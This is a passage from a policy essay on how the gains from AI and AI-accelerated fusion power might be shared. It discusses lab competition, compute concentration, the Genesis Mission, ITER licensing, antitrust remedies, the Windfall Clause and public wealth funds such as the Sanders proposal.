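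Competition between the leading laboratories also limits each one's power. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and Google's agents extended the refutation of Grad's conjecture within weeks of the first results. Customers can also switch to cheaper models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), says these can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. The remaining 5% would presumably include the hardest research, where a lead matters most.

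History gives some reason to think inventing a technology first matters less than using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general technologies, such as electricity, make a country powerful when they spread through its whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States gained more because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and used new machine tools in many industries. Japan led in parts of consumer electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers. By this reasoning, a country with slightly worse AI could overtake the inventor if it used AI much more widely.

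Ding's argument gives more reason to doubt that inventors will dominate than to expect equality between countries. Ding predicts that some countries will adopt AI much better than others, which could still widen the gap between them. The argument also assumes that adoption depends on training skilled people, which is slow. AI that could install itself, redesign a factory and teach the staff might shorten that step for late adopters as well as leaders, which would make past transitions a poor guide.

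### Unreleased models and computing capacity

Raschka's figure of 93 days covers only models the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used a new model internally for four months before releasing it, the true gap would be about seven months. The company could spend that time using the model to build the next one. Companies also have the most reason to hold back their most capable models, either because they are dangerous or because they are valuable.

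The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggest that at least two companies had private models of similar ability in October. A company is therefore more likely to have a secret lead over the public than over every rival. But both companies are American, so their rivalry spreads control among firms more than among countries.

Computing capacity is a larger problem for the optimistic view, because downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to run it. Suppose two groups have the same model, but one can run a million copies and the other a thousand. If the cost of running each copy falls 13-fold, they can run 13 million and 13,000, so both can do more but their shares stay the same. Tabarrok (2026) similarly argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because those companies' models are getting cheaper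 too.

A few organisations and countries hold most of that capacity. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China 15%. Company-owned systems provided about 80% of the total. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough, but sampling error alone would not easily explain such a large American lead. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips.

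The cost of staying at the frontier of AI is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is about three quarters of the roughly $13 billion the fusion industry has raised in its history, and very few firms could match it. New open-weight models also depend on companies that can afford to train them and choose to give them away, which they could stop doing. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires, so outsiders can use these models but can't easily reproduce them.

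A million copies of an AI model could search for software flaws or trade shares, and adding more copies would keep helping. In fusion, the copies would soon have to wait for slow physical tests. Whoever owns a large share of the computing power would therefore have less control over fusion than over fields in which a computer can test the answer.

The spread of AI helps citizens by making it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, or for a small group to seize power with AI that nobody else has. But it doesn't restore the bargaining power that workers would lose to automation, and they could lose it sooner if any employer can download a cheap model.

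## What arrangements could spread the gains?

People can spread the gains from AI and fusion by sharing knowledge, income or control. An arrangement that shares one of these may not share the others. *Democratising AI* (2023), for example, treats profit sharing as only one of several meanings of its title.

### The Genesis Mission

A government can widen access to research by providing data and computers. The United States is trying this with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models. Approved outside researchers can also use it.

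Fusion is one of the order's priority fields. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, wants commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is at least a decade before Cowley expects a commercial reactor.

Gil said in June 2026 that the mission had received more than 5,000 proposals (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). By October the department had chosen 297 projects, or fewer than 6% (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Fusion is among the subjects of UW–Madison's awards (UW–Madison News, *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI*, 2026). Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million, partly as computing time and access to AI models (Department of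 Energy, 2026).

These figures measure activity and don't show that fusion research is going faster. The order also requires a yearly report on measurable scientific advances, which should be a better test. The first report is due in November 2026.

Private partners get fairly generous terms. Under the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a company can keep the patents on what it invents, and the government gets a free licence for its own purposes. The company can also choose to keep its data and models private for some years. So a fusion company could use public data and public computers to design a better magnet, then charge everyone except the government to use it.

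The government keeps "march-in rights", which let it make a company license an invention to others if, for example, the company doesn't offer the benefits to the public on reasonable terms. But no federal agency used this power in the first 40 years after Congress created it in 1980, despite several petitions about expensive drugs, so it is unreliable protection for fusion customers.

Genesis spreads knowledge mainly among American laboratories, universities and firms. Foreign organisations need a waiver to take part, and products based on the inventions must normally be made in the United States. For two years, companies that keep their data private need permission to license their results to foreign-controlled firms, unless they release those results to everyone. Japan has negotiated its own $1 billion partnership to share information.

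Funding is the mission's main weakness. Gil told Axios that it needs more money from Congress and a law to protect it from future administrations. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. Moving money from experiments to AI could slow fusion down, because experiments more often limit progress.

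### ITER's rules and open software

ITER's members agreed to broader sharing in an annex to the project's 2006 treaty. A member that invents something while working on ITER owns the invention, but has to let the other members use it free of charge for fusion research. It can charge them for commercial use, but it has to grant them a licence on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. The rules are looser for technology that a supplier already had, and suppliers can keep their existing trade secrets.

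This is much more open than an ordinary patent, whose owner can refuse everyone. Open software is even less restricted. For example, anyone in any country can use, change or sell the TORAX simulator without asking Google DeepMind. A free reactor design would help less, since the plant would still be expensive.

ITER's members also govern the project jointly through a council. This arrangement has proved durable, as Russia stayed in the project and kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. However, no African or South American country is a member, and the rules cover only work done for ITER. If Commonwealth Fusion Systems or Helion builds the first working plant, it will owe ITER's members nothing for technology it developed separately.

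### When one company owns the model and the plant

Access to patents may not help much if one company still controls the market. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly, Bell, settled a competition case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in a 2020 study that this led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries, but had no effect in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut out competitors.

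A company that owned both the best AI and a fusion business could do something similar. It might refuse to let rival developers use its model, charge them more than its own engineers pay, or sell its cheapest electricity to its own data centres. Google develops AI, owns part of Commonwealth Fusion Systems and has agreed to buy electricity from it, though no single company yet controls both technologies.

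Competition authorities could block a merger that would create such a company, split the company up, or require it to sell access to the model on equal terms. Electricity regulators have used comparable remedies. In 1996 the United States ordered owners of transmission lines to carry their rivals' power on the same terms as their own, and the European Union later required large power companies to separate transmission from generation.

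These remedies change control as well as income, and they help anyone who buys electricity or AI in the country concerned. But they are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. The world's best AI model at the start of such a case would be obsolete long before it ended. Authorities would do better to set conditions early, such as when they approve a merger or a government funds the research.

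### Plants and power lines for poorer countries

Competition alone wouldn't make fusion affordable in countries where borrowing is expensive. At 12% interest, the capital cost of a plant's electricity is more than twice what it is at 3%. Development banks could make up much of that difference with cheap loans, or with guarantees that persuade private lenders to charge less. In 2025 the World Bank ended its long refusal to finance nuclear power, but it would probably want to see a fusion plant run for several years before lending for one.

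Money for power lines and small solar systems would help people without electricity more than fusion would, and sooner. The World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. Larger grids would also have room for fusion plants later.

Licensing terms could also spread the gains. Since 2010 the Medicines Patent Pool, a public health organisation backed by the United Nations, has negotiated licences that let other manufacturers sell HIV drugs cheaply in poorer countries. A similar licence might let an Indian company build fusion plants for African grids and pay the inventor a small royalty. The inventor would lose little, because it would sell few plants in Africa at full price.

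Fusion would be a harder case than drugs, because a competent manufacturer can copy a pill from its patent but would need years of help to build a reactor. A company that had developed its design through Genesis would also need a waiver to have the parts made in India.

Lenders could also make a poor country less dependent on the plant's maker by requiring the maker to train local operators and to leave copies of its software and drawings with a neutral organisation.

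### The Windfall Clause

Subsidised loans need funding, and taxpayers in rich countries may not want to provide it. AI companies could provide it instead. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these companies sign a binding promise, before they know who will succeed, to give away part of any extremely large profits. The money could be spent in any country. As with income tax, a higher rate would apply to each further slice of profits, with the slices set as shares of world output.

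Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level, and one company makes a profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5% of it.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

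The company would owe about $371 billion, or 12% of its profit. That is well above the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024, but only about $45 per person worldwide. The money would do far more good if it went to the poorest people than if everyone got an equal share.

A fusion company would probably owe nothing under the clause. If it sold a tenth of the world's electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, it would take in about $250 billion a year. Even if 40% of that were profit, the total would be $100 billion, which is below the $120 billion threshold. The clause could therefore spread the profits from an AI that solved fusion, but probably not the profits from selling fusion power.

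O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might sign because the promise costs little while success is unlikely. They consider a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, and put the expected cost of its promise at about $650 million in present value. Their 10% discount rate seems to give a figure nearer $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either. By the same reasoning, a company will become less willing to sign as its prospects improve. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, the promise may no longer be cheap for the leading companies.

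Enforcement is the clause's main weakness. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and could look for loopholes or pressure judges and lawmakers. A longer report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), suggests choosing courts with wide reach and giving the recipients any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. Enforcement also depends on local law. *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies several differences from Delaware law that could make the clause difficult to enforce in Britain.

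A company can also renegotiate a promise without breaking the law. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit may profit from the change, but it no longer has a claim to all returns above a limit. Still, shares are probably safer than a promise about distant profits, because the recipient owns something from the start.

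### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns shares and other investments on behalf of citizens. Norway's fund invests the state's oil and gas income abroad, and the government normally spends about 3% of the fund's value each year on public services. Alaska saves at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a fund that has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982.

Several people proposed similar funds for AI in 2026. In April OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund with payments to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman has since suggested that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's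 *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Trump has also said he is open to giving the public a stake, according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, which also mentions a South Korean official's proposal for a "citizen dividend".

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake. His June 2026 bill would make the biggest American AI companies hand over half their shares, which he values at $7 trillion (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The table assumes that both American proposals cover the same companies and pay out 5% a year.

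| Fund | Value per person | Yearly payout per person |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Over $300,000 | About $9,000, through public services |
| Alaska | Over $100,000 | About $5,000, of which $1,000 was cash in 2025 |
| Sanders's 50% stake | About $20,000 | About $1,000 |
| Altman's 5% stake | About $2,000 | About $100 |

At today's share prices, even the Sanders fund would replace only a small part of a lost wage. It would pay much more if AI companies came to earn a large share of national income, which is also when people would need it most. That is a good reason for a fund to hold AI shares, but the fund would do badly if AI profits disappointed. Norway instead uses income from one industry to buy shares in thousands of companies in others. Cameron (2026) objects more broadly in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too unlike the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds.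 One important difference is that an oil field can't move abroad.

National funds also leave out most of the world. An American fund would pay nothing to a Nigerian who lost their job because of American AI, and Nigeria's government has little to invest in a fund of its own.

Citizens can't be certain of their dividends either. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Legislators have since set the amount each year and spent most of the fund's payout on public services.

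### Investment and control

Both the Windfall Clause and public ownership could discourage investment. Suppose a company whose profits exceed 10% of world output is considering a project that would earn 20% a year. If corporate tax took 25% of the profit and the clause took 50%, shareholders would get a return of only 5% a year and might invest elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that profits on this scale are very unlikely, so the clause should hardly affect investment today. This reply is less convincing for a company already close to such profits.

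Norway has a better approach. It taxes oil profits at 78%, yet companies keep investing, partly because the state bears a similar share of their costs. Suppose a $100 investment returns $120 a year later. If the state covers 78% of the cost and takes 78% of the proceeds, the company puts in $22 and gets back $26.40, so it still earns 20%. A windfall formula could work similarly, although the public would then share the losses from failed projects.

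The Sanders bill would be harder on new companies. It calls the transfer of shares a one-time tax, but the tax would also apply to any company that later grew large enough, according to Newsday, so founders would expect to lose half their shares if they succeeded. Columbia Gorge News quotes critics who think the bill would drive companies abroad. Some might leave, but the United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, and data centres are hard to move.

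Sharing income doesn't by itself give people a say over the AI, and that say may matter more than the money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause leaves control in private hands, and any shares it distributed would carry no votes. Norway's fund votes its shares but can own no more than 10% of any listed company.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his Senate office, Bernie Sanders proposes changing who controls the companies. The government would use its votes and half the seats on each board to block harmful decisions. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the votes.

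This would give citizens some influence through elections, but it would also give a president's nominees great power over every leading AI company. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that public ownership could lead to government surveillance of the whole population. The objection is serious because heads of government are probably better placed than companies to seize power with AI. Long terms for commissioners, and a rule that no party could appoint a majority, would reduce the danger but not remove it.

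Ownership could also make the government a worse regulator, because strict safety rules might lower the value of its shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want "insurance against regulation". Giving the fund non-voting shares and the regulator no financial interest in the companies would avoid much of this conflict. Citizens would then get an income from the fund and exercise control through laws that apply to every AI company, whether or not the public owns shares in it.
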